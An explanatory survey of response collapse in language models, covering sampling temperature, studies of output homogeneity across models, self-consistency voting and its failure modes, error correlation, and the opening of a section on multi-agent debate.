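# Debate, self-consistency and multi-agent deliberation as methods against response collapse in language models

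## What is response collapse, and what would escaping it mean?

Response collapse occurs when a language model's outputs concentrate on one answer, or a few near-identical ones, although other good answers exist or the favoured answer is wrong. For example, a model asked for a joke by a thousand people may tell most of them the same one, and a model given the same hard arithmetic problem ten times may make the same mistake in eight of its answers. Researchers also call parts of this phenomenon mode collapse, diversity collapse or homogenization.

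Two families of remedy leave the model unchanged and use extra computation on each question. Self-consistency samples several independent chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model (agents) answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds before settling on one final answer. Whether either method helps depends on the kind of collapse and on what the user wanted.

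### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. At T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and near zero the program always picks the top one (greedy decoding). Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even.

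Suppose only two continuations matter, "river" at 90% and "thief" at 10%. At a temperature (T) of 2, the split becomes 75 to 25, and at T = 0.5 it becomes about 99 to 1. Reaching 60 to 40 takes a temperature above 5, at which point the thousands of nonsensical tokens omitted here would take most of the probability. At T = 1, ten fresh samples contain "river" nine times on average, and about a third of the time all ten are "river". Each sample is independent of the earlier ones, so a model that has just produced "river" a thousand times still has a 90% chance of producing it again.

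Top-p sampling, another common setting, sharpens the peak further. It keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p = 0.9 and a top token at 90% or more, that set has one member, so the model always picks that token.

Temperature also cannot add anything new. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves this for temperature applied to whole answers: the set of possible answers and their order stay fixed, and only the probability moves among them. (Since the formula above never gives a token exactly zero, the practical trouble is usually an answer so rare that nobody will ever see it.)

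It is less clear how much raising the temperature helps in practice. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that measured diversity rises steadily with temperature. The gain looks small for ideas, though. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o produced 990 ideas at each setting, and going from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the number of categories they covered from 22 to 23. At 2.0 the text was often garbled. One possible explanation for both results is that raising the temperature varies the wording well before it varies the ideas. Quality also suffers. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that a temperature of about 1.9 brought a model's entropy, a measure of spread, up to that of its training text, but the model's text scored worse than the training text on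 both quality measures.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, including preference training, seems to reduce diversity far more than lowering the temperature does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that diversity fell 62% between a base model and a fine-tuned reasoning version, but 11% when the base model moved from its recommended sampling settings to cooler ones. Many users can no longer control the temperature anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol has no temperature parameter, and when Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, requested temperature 0 from 105 models through a routing service, the answers from 47 of them varied as much as before. Those 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

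### Three forms of collapse

Parikh's census illustrates how one model's repetition differs from agreement among many models. Parikh asked each of the 105 models to reply in one word to 96 prompts like "Name a tree", eight times each. Scoring required only exact matching.

A single model repeating itself is the form of response collapse that follows directly from a peaked distribution. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories. Its successor, v3.2, did so in only 7, so repetition can differ a lot between related models.

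Agreement between different models is a separate matter, because nothing in the sampling procedure connects them. Yet *oak* made up 95% of all the tree answers and *hammer* 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time. *Mustard* made up 91% of the condiment answers other than *ketchup*. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with older surveys of American undergraduates, in which an average of 36% of people gave the most common first response. For the models, the figure was 69%. The procedures differ, since the students were listing as many examples as they could, but that difference alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

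One of these forms can occur without the other. Claude Fable 5 answered *gouda* in all eight runs when asked for a cheese, while most other models answer differently. A user who asks only Fable therefore sees no variety, but including Fable among five models adds some.

In the remaining form, several samples, from one model or from many, give the same wrong answer to a question that has a right one. Ten samples of a sum that all contain the same slip look like strong confirmation but provide little more evidence than one, so how well voting works depends heavily on whether samples share errors. Evidence of the other two forms does not establish this one. Yulia Tsvetkov, a co-author of the best-known study of collapse, told the University of Washington's Allen School that convergence could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". That worry is reasonable, but the study used prompts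 with no correct answer, so it did not measure such errors.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They extracted 26,070 open-ended queries, meaning queries with many good answers, from real conversations between users and chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries, and the main paper covers 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

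To compare answers, the team used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When one model answered a query 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered the average similarity only slightly, from 0.821 to 0.781.

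In a well-known example, 25 models gave 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The answers' embeddings, reduced to a two-dimensional plot, formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The study tested a higher temperature only in combination with min-p sampling, which cuts off improbable tokens at a threshold that depends on how confident the model is. At temperature 2.0 with min-p, fewer answers were near-copies, but 81% of response pairs still exceeded 0.7 similarity and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. Because the study changed both settings together, its results don't show the effect of temperature alone.

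Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study judged a similarity of 0.8 only against pairs of answers to different prompts, which score around 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score higher than that. So they looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Part of the measured similarity therefore comes from the two texts being on the same topic, but not all of it, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

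Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label what each time metaphor compared time to. Among 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore contain one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two real clusters. This is arguably a worse concentration than the plot suggested, but it leaves more hope for remedies because the alternatives do appear with enough sampling. A procedure that searches the samples for something different could find them, but one that returns the most frequent sample will discard them.

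Neither paper had a human baseline, and people have also long used the river as a metaphor. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied a baseline for 390 other prompts in 13 languages, with about three answers per prompt from different volunteers. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models (23 of them, all open-weight) and 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. The fair comparison is between different people and different models, since a person can't be resampled. The models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, but the gap is smaller than the headline figures for repetition suggest. Switching models also produced more variety than asking one model again.

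### One correct answer, or many good ones

Giving the same answer every time is a fault only on some tasks. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks by what kind of variation a user would want. One of its examples, "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", has one right answer, so a model that varies its answer is wrong some of the time. Another, "Name one Spanish-speaking country", has about twenty, so a model that always picks the same one has collapsed.

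The goals of finding one correct answer and producing a varied set of good ones call for opposite treatment of the dominant answer, the one a model gives most often. Suppose a model is given another of Jain and colleagues' questions, how many divisors 196 has, and correctly answers nine in 80% of samples. In a plurality vote over ten independent samples, where the most frequent answer wins with or without a majority, nine would win more than 96% of the time, which removes most of the errors.

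The same arithmetic applies when users ask for a metaphor about time and 80% of samples use the river. Voting reduces the share of users who receive some other metaphor from one in five to fewer than one in twenty-five. It amplifies the most common answer, as designed, but here the problem was that one answer was already too common.

Increasing diversity can also reduce accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's outputs more varied, which may please someone who wants twenty story openings, but *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) shows that it degrades mathematical reasoning. One badly sampled token at a sensitive position in a derivation makes everything after it go wrong.

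Variety is useful even when there is only one right answer. Jain and colleagues note that solutions to a maths problem can use different strategies and still reach the same result. Voting over several solutions benefits from this variety, because if every solution repeats the same flawed derivation, the vote cannot correct the error. Variety here is only a means of finding the right answer, so the user never needs to see it.

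### The measures

For questions with a right answer, the basic measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the final output is correct. Another measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is independently right with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 20% of the time has a pass@10 of about 89%. But a person or program must still pick out the right sample. If one particular wrong answer appears in 60% of the samples, a vote will usually return that answer instead.

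Samples that resemble each other also waste computation. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) reports a familiar trade-off in diffusion language models, which produce near-duplicates at low temperature and varied but often incoherent answers at temperatures of 1.5 and above.

Self-BLEU is an older measure of variety that takes less compute. BLEU scores how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output against the others and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. It compares only wording, so two river metaphors in different words would score as diverse.

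The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. It works in three steps:

1. Fill an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair of outputs, where each output has similarity 1 with itself.
2. Divide K by n and compute the eigenvalues λ of the result. The similarity function has to be of a type (positive semidefinite) that keeps them from going negative, and they always add up to 1.
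3. Take the exponential of their entropy: Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the outputs are identical (s = 1), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is 1. If they are unrelated (s = 0), the eigenvalues are both ½, the entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325, and the score is about 1.38.

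The Vendi score's advantage over an average of similarities appears in larger sets. When the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of answer doubles from four to eight, the Vendi score also doubles, but the average dissimilarity rises only from 0.75 to 0.875.

But any flaw in the similarity function also affects the Vendi score. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of 0.70 for different ideas about the same prompt. At that similarity, two different metaphors score about 1.53 rather than 2. A small difference between two Vendi scores may therefore reflect a large difference in ideas, or the reverse. Nonsense also counts as variety. In Davey and colleagues' data, the smallest models looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the output, they found incoherent strings. Friedman and Dieng themselves recommend pairing the score with a measure of quality.

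Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared, and for debates there are two natural choices. Within-session diversity compares the agents' answers within one complete debate on a prompt. Between-run diversity compares the final outputs when the whole debate is repeated on the same prompt. If ten agents propose ten different metaphors but settle on the river every time, within-session diversity is high and between-run diversity is close to the minimum. Users see only the final outputs, so between-run diversity measures the variety they get.

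## When does a vote over several samples correct the usual answer, and when does it confirm it?

Self-consistency suits questions with one right answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it as a replacement for greedy decoding. Researchers had recently found that models solve more problems when they write out their intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering. Self-consistency samples many such chains for the same question:

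1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt, each ending in "The answer is" and a result.
2. Sample m responses independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and discard the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

The output is argmax_a Σ 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the final answer of the i-th response and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

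In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between them. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on a final answer more than mistaken ones do.

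Greedy decoding follows a single chain of reasoning, but the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the chains that end in it. Suppose the greedy chain ends in 40, and chains ending in 40 have a combined probability of 20%, against 60% for those ending in 25. Greedy decoding will return 40 every time, while a vote over enough samples will nearly always return 25. Voting can therefore correct an error that comes from following one bad chain, but it can't help if most of the chains lead to the same wrong answer.

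Because the procedure discards the reasoning, a faulty chain counts as much as a sound one. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US, its greedy answer was yes. Some sampled chains corrected this to no, but one of them used population figures for the two cities that Wang and colleagues acknowledged were not exactly right.

In the original experiments, voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of common sense. UL2, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. The baseline was one greedy answer, so the vote used about 40 times the computation, although most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Variety in the reasoning seems to have mattered more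 than the voting. When the team shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 ways and took a vote over the greedy answers, another Google model, LaMDA, improved from 17.1% to 19.2% on GSM8K. Voting over 40 sampled chains of reasoning raised its accuracy to 27.7%. All of these models are long obsolete, and the size of the gains is specific to models of that period.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with only two possible answers, and suppose each sample is independently right with probability p. A vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are:

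P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent samples has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the vote is right 32% of the time. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Voting amplifies whatever advantage or disadvantage the individual samples start with, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem (1785).

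With more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the correct one even when each sample has less than a 50% chance of being correct, provided that the errors are spread over different wrong answers. The table below keeps the chance of a correct sample at 40% and changes only how the other 60% is divided among the wrong answers. Ties are broken at random.

| Wrong answers | Accuracy with 5 votes | Accuracy with very many votes |
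|---|---|---|
| One, at 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Two, at 30% each | 45% | 100% |
| Six, at 10% each | 60% | 100% |

A single sample is equally accurate in all three rows, but voting lowers accuracy in the first and raises it a lot in the last. The effect depends on whether the correct answer is the most common one, and on how much more common it is than the next most common answer.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that a plurality vote converges on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows, so accuracy on a benchmark converges on the share of questions on which that answer is right. They call this limit the modal ceiling. To measure it, they used an existing set of 256 answers by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The accuracy of voting levelled off at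 45% by about 64 samples, although the correct answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems.

The cases in the lower rows of the table were common in the same data. Correct answers made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came on problems where the model was usually wrong but its wrong answers were scattered.

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, a small vote can still be right by luck, but adding samples removes that chance. Accuracy over a whole benchmark can therefore rise at first, as votes on easy questions settle on the right answer, and then fall as votes on hard questions settle on the wrong one. Bay and Yearick use this to explain earlier reports that voting accuracy doesn't always increase with the number of samples.

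### How many independent samples is a vote worth?

Researchers often describe the problem of repeated mistakes with a formula from survey statistics. Let ρ be the correlation between one sample's being right and another's being right. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation. If N samples each have probability p of being right, the variance of the share that are right is

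p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For independent samples ρ is 0, and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent samples that would have the same variance:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 40 samples and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size N_eff is 40/12.7, or about 3. Drawing more samples barely helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

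*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) predicts the accuracy of a two-answer majority vote by putting N_eff into a normal approximation. If each sample is right 60% of the time, the majority of 40 independent votes would be right about 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes, the approximation gives about 64%, roughly the accuracy of three independent votes.

For votes, though, the formula is only a heuristic. Bay and Yearick point out that it is exact for estimating a model's accuracy, which is a different task from choosing an answer. The correlation ρ depends only on whether samples are right or wrong, so it is the same for six scattered errors as for six identical ones. The table above shows how much that difference matters.

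The value of ρ also depends on what one pools. Across all the MATH-500 problems, Bay and Yearick found a correlation of 0.40, which would make any number of samples worth at most 2.5 independent ones. Nearly all of that correlation arose because some problems are harder than others. When they compared five separate sampling sessions on the same problem, the correlation was 0.0007, effectively zero, as one would expect when each sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Forty samples are therefore 40 independent draws from one model, and they give good evidence about what that model usually answers but much weaker evidence about what is true.

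ρ is easy to mismeasure. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used the formula to motivate giving different prompts to different voters in a mathematics competition, then estimated ρ for each problem from the number of correct votes. All 19 estimates were negative, and Nitarach concluded that there was no correlation left to remove. But the estimator takes p from the same N votes, so it always equals −1/(N − 1), whatever the votes were, and carries no information about correlation. This gives −0.5 for three votes and −0.143 for eight, exactly the values in the paper. The competition scores are better evidence. The voters solved 38 to 40 of the 50 problems with mixed prompts, against an average of 39.3 with a single prompt.

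### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree

If voting works because errors are scattered across different answers, then its usefulness for newer models depends on whether their errors are still scattered. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with older models doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning, because the models also differ in training data, size and much else.

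Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, got around this with Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The study tested Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters in both modes, along with two reasoning models from the Olmo family and two non-reasoning models from Google's Gemma family. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, that made eight models. Each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 samples. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition mathematics with open-ended answers, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with ten options.

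Althoubi measured how much the errors cluster with a collision index. For a question with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the chance that two of a question's wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. If a question has five wrong samples, three saying 12 and two saying 15, the index is (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4), or 0.4. It is 1 if all five agree and 0 if all five differ. Althoubi averaged it over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

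Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. The results for the smaller model are typical. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on |
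|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The index may rise with reasoning on because the model then fails on fewer and presumably harder questions, which perhaps attract the same wrong answer in either mode. To check this, Althoubi kept only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in nine comparisons, by a median of 0.124, and the tenth had too few questions to use. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, and all come from two sets of weights in one model family, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure.

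Althoubi also reports that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on the mathematics benchmarks to between 43% and 65% of the earlier count. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers anyway.

### Why total accuracy hides the effect

On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one gained both reasoning models and other models about a quarter of the accuracy they had left to gain. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models, which had about 4 points left to gain, and by 3.5 points for the other four models, which had about 14.

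The explanation lies in the last two columns of the table. Althoubi calls the mostly wrong questions the danger zone, because on the rest the correct answer wins almost regardless of how the errors are distributed. Reasoning has two opposite effects here:

- Inside the danger zone, clustered errors make it harder for a correct minority to win. Where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote still picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. There were too few such questions to be confident of this difference.
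- The danger zone itself shrinks. Averaged over the ten Qwen3 comparisons, it fell from 36.9% of questions to 13.6%, making it 2.7 times smaller.

The first effect lowers the vote's accuracy, and the second reduces the number of questions on which this can happen. Total accuracy combines the two effects, so it doesn't show either one separately. They come closest to cancelling on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks together, the reasoning models achieved 16.3% of the available gain and the other models 9.1%, so the balance favoured the reasoning models.

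None of this justifies turning reasoning off to get better votes. On MATH-500, one answer from the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning was right 94.8% of the time and took about 5,300 tokens. A vote over eight answers without reasoning was right 89.4% of the time and took about 9,600 tokens.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested whether giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident improves the vote. The seven weighting methods used signals such as the probability of the answer tokens, the length of the response and the number of hedging words. Across all eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

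The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The signals were also inconsistent between reasoning modes. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the answer tokens was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on. One possible reason is that the model has already settled on an answer by the end of a long chain, so the probability reflects how firmly it holds that answer.

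Other results are similar. *When are likely answers right?* (2026), which also used Qwen3 models, found that weighting votes by probability often did worse than counting them equally. In 2022, Wang and colleagues' best weighting scheme scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for an unweighted count.

### When most questions get worse but the average improves

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting affects accuracy on individual questions. The study sampled two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. A question counted as a backfire if a vote over 64 samples had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

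| Model | Questions on which voting backfired | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

So voting harmed most questions while raising overall accuracy. For example, a model might be right 20% of the time on each of two questions, where its most common answer is wrong, and 45% of the time on a third, where its most common answer is right. A vote over enough samples would bring its accuracy to 0% on the first two and 100% on the third. Accuracy would fall on two of the three questions, but the average would rise from 28% to 33%.

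The backfire rate counts a question as harmed even if the model used to get it right only one time in twenty and voting removed that chance, so it is not the share of correct answers lost to voting. Voting still gave both models slightly higher scores. Llama's score was also close to the 25% expected from guessing, which makes its high backfire rate less surprising.

Agreement among samples is not always a good guide to which questions to vote on. Wang and colleagues found that it tracked accuracy on GSM8K and suggested using it as a measure of confidence. But on GPQA-Diamond, when at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Bahuguna tried accepting the leading answer from eight samples if at least three-quarters agreed, and voting over 64 otherwise. For Qwen this gave 36.8% accuracy, practically the same as always using 64 samples,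 so it saved computation without avoiding the harm from voting.

Bahuguna leaves open why agreement fails. Althoubi proposes that reasoning causes the failure by concentrating errors, but this can't explain Bahuguna's results because neither model was a reasoning model. A simpler possibility is that GPQA's wrong options were written to be plausible, and a model can make most of its errors by choosing the same plausible option, with or without reasoning.

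Stronger models have the same problem, though on fewer questions. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues on financial questions, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly about nine times in ten. Of their errors, 60% came with at least 80% consistency across rewordings of the question.

A vote can also go wrong because it is too small. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples, using two models of at most a billion parameters. Voting turned a correct greedy answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions, and a wrong one into a correct one on 4% to 12.5%. Overall, voting raised accuracy in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, a compressed version of the smaller model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two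 of the five votes. Five samples were probably too few to show which answer the model gives most often, so many of these errors look like sampling noise rather than convergence on a wrong answer.

### Smaller gains on stronger models

As models improve, voting has fewer errors to correct on easy benchmarks. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the smaller model, Flash-Lite, was 0.4 percentage points more accurate with 20 samples than with one. On MATH-500, the larger model, Pro, scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one sample.

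Loo concludes that self-consistency should be reserved for problems that a model can't reliably solve in one attempt. That seems right given the extra compute it takes, but the study tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is one question. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to noise from the extra samples, but it could easily be chance. Loo also had a second model read the samples and choose the most consistent answer, so some of the errors may come from that model rather than from voting.

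A small gain near the ceiling can also be a large improvement in reliability. Going from 98% to 99.6% removes four-fifths of the remaining errors, which may justify the extra samples if errors have serious consequences. Harder questions still leave room for larger gains. In Althoubi's data, eight votes raised the reasoning models' accuracy on AIME by 9.2 points.

### Rescuing a correct minority

When the correct answer is among the samples but loses the vote, a better way of choosing could recover it. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) tried to do this in *ARBITER*, using only further output from the same model.

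Their method starts with an ordinary vote over 24 samples and compares the winner with the runner-up. It then generates two more sets of solutions. For one, the model first states in a sentence how it interprets the question. For the other, the prompt supplies an interpretation taken from one of the two competing answers and asks the model to solve the problem again. The method combines the three counts into a score:

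Δ = ln((b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)) + r_f ln((f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)) + r_g ln((g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1))

Here b, f and g are the numbers of original, self-interpreted and guided solutions that reach each answer, where 1 marks the winner and 2 the runner-up. The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of self-interpreted and guided solutions that reach either of these two answers, so a set that mostly produces other answers counts for less. The runner-up replaces the winner only if Δ is positive.

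In one of the paper's examples, the winner led by 18 votes to 4 in the original sample, but the runner-up led by 13 to 8 in the second set and 4 to 0 in the third. With both weights at 1, the score is −1.34 + 0.44 + 1.61 = 0.71, so the runner-up replaces the winner. The last term, which comes from only four solutions, would have overturned the original vote even without the second set.

Cai and colleagues tested the method with three models on three mathematics benchmarks. It overrode the vote 168 times. These changes corrected 78 wrong answers, made 35 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the other 55 cases. The net gain was 43 correct answers out of 6,267, or about 0.7%. The gains ranged from 0 to 3 percentage points across models and benchmarks, and the largest was for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500.

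ARBITER also uses more computation than the vote it is compared with. On GSM8K, the team found that a plain vote over 56 samples was no better than one over 24, which suggests that the gains there weren't simply due to more sampling. They also tried many bolder methods, including asking the model to review its own solutions, but most of these changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Many questions have a correct minority answer, but the model has little ability to recognize it.

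When the vote is wrong, often none of the samples is correct. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open-weight reasoning models 150 competition problems and took 16 samples on each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was correct 87.7% of the time. Only 43% of the wrong votes had a correct answer among the samples, so even a perfect method of choosing would have failed on the other 57%.

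Ma and Zhang then generated eight further responses per problem and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When these responses were more reasoning from the same model, they rarely changed the answer, and never did when the rule required seven or eight to agree. It worked better to have the model write eight programs and run them on a computer. With a threshold of six matching outputs, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and spoiled none. The numbers are small, and the study can't show that running the code made the difference. Still, a calculation done outside the model could plausibly correct an arithmetic mistake that another chain of reasoning would repeat.

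### Voting on free text

Counting votes requires answers that match exactly. Numbers and multiple-choice letters can match, but two good summaries of the same article will almost never be identical, so each summary would get one vote.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) replaces the vote count with the model's judgement. It puts all the sampled responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. If a question calls for a list of names, for instance, the sampled lists may all differ, but the model can choose the one whose names appear most often in the others. The paper also applies the method to long summaries and code.

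Using a model to judge the responses adds a step to every question, and that model may have its own biases. *Latent Self-Consistency* (2025) raises both objections and instead trains a few special tokens, which are added to the end of each response to produce embeddings for comparing the responses. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) builds a new response from the segments on which several samples agree, so a good passage in an otherwise poor response isn't lost.

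All three methods still favour what the samples have in common. That is reasonable for a factual summary, where a claim that appears in only one sample is more likely to be made up. When the task is to write a metaphor about time, they would again select the usual comparison to a river.

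## How does debate between model instances work, and what did it first show?

In multi-agent debate, model instances can challenge a common mistake with an argument that exposes it, which a vote doesn't allow. Two designs that appeared in 2023 use debate to improve the models' own answers. In the debates that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, models instead argue opposite sides to help a human judge decide.

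A puzzle from one of the two papers is useful for comparing them. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of B without slipping. How many times does A turn? The correct answer is 4. If A has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr, and A turns once for every 2πr its centre moves. It is easy to answer 3 by mistake, because B's circumference is three times A's.

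### Agents that revise together

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which they first released as a preprint in 2023, used several copies of one model:

1. Each agent answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. A program pastes the other agents' full responses into a new message to each agent and asks for an updated answer. The agent's own earlier response stays in its context.
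3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. Within a round, all the agents work from the same set of earlier responses.
4. The program returns the most common final answer.

The first answers count as round one, so the usual setting of three agents and two rounds gives each agent one chance to revise and produces six responses. If the three agents finish with three different answers, the code that Du and colleagues released returns the first agent's answer.

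Suppose two agents answer 3 to the circle puzzle and one answers 4. A vote would return 3. In a debate, each agent that answered 3 reads one solution that matches its own and one that doesn't, while the agent that answered 4 reads two that contradict its own. The group can still reach 4 if that agent keeps its answer and one of the others switches after reading its explanation of the extra turn.

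Debate can also return an answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote can't do. When Du and colleagues asked two agents to compute 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, they answered 269 and 369. After reading each other's responses, both gave the correct answer, 275. The paper reports "many cases" of this kind but doesn't count them.

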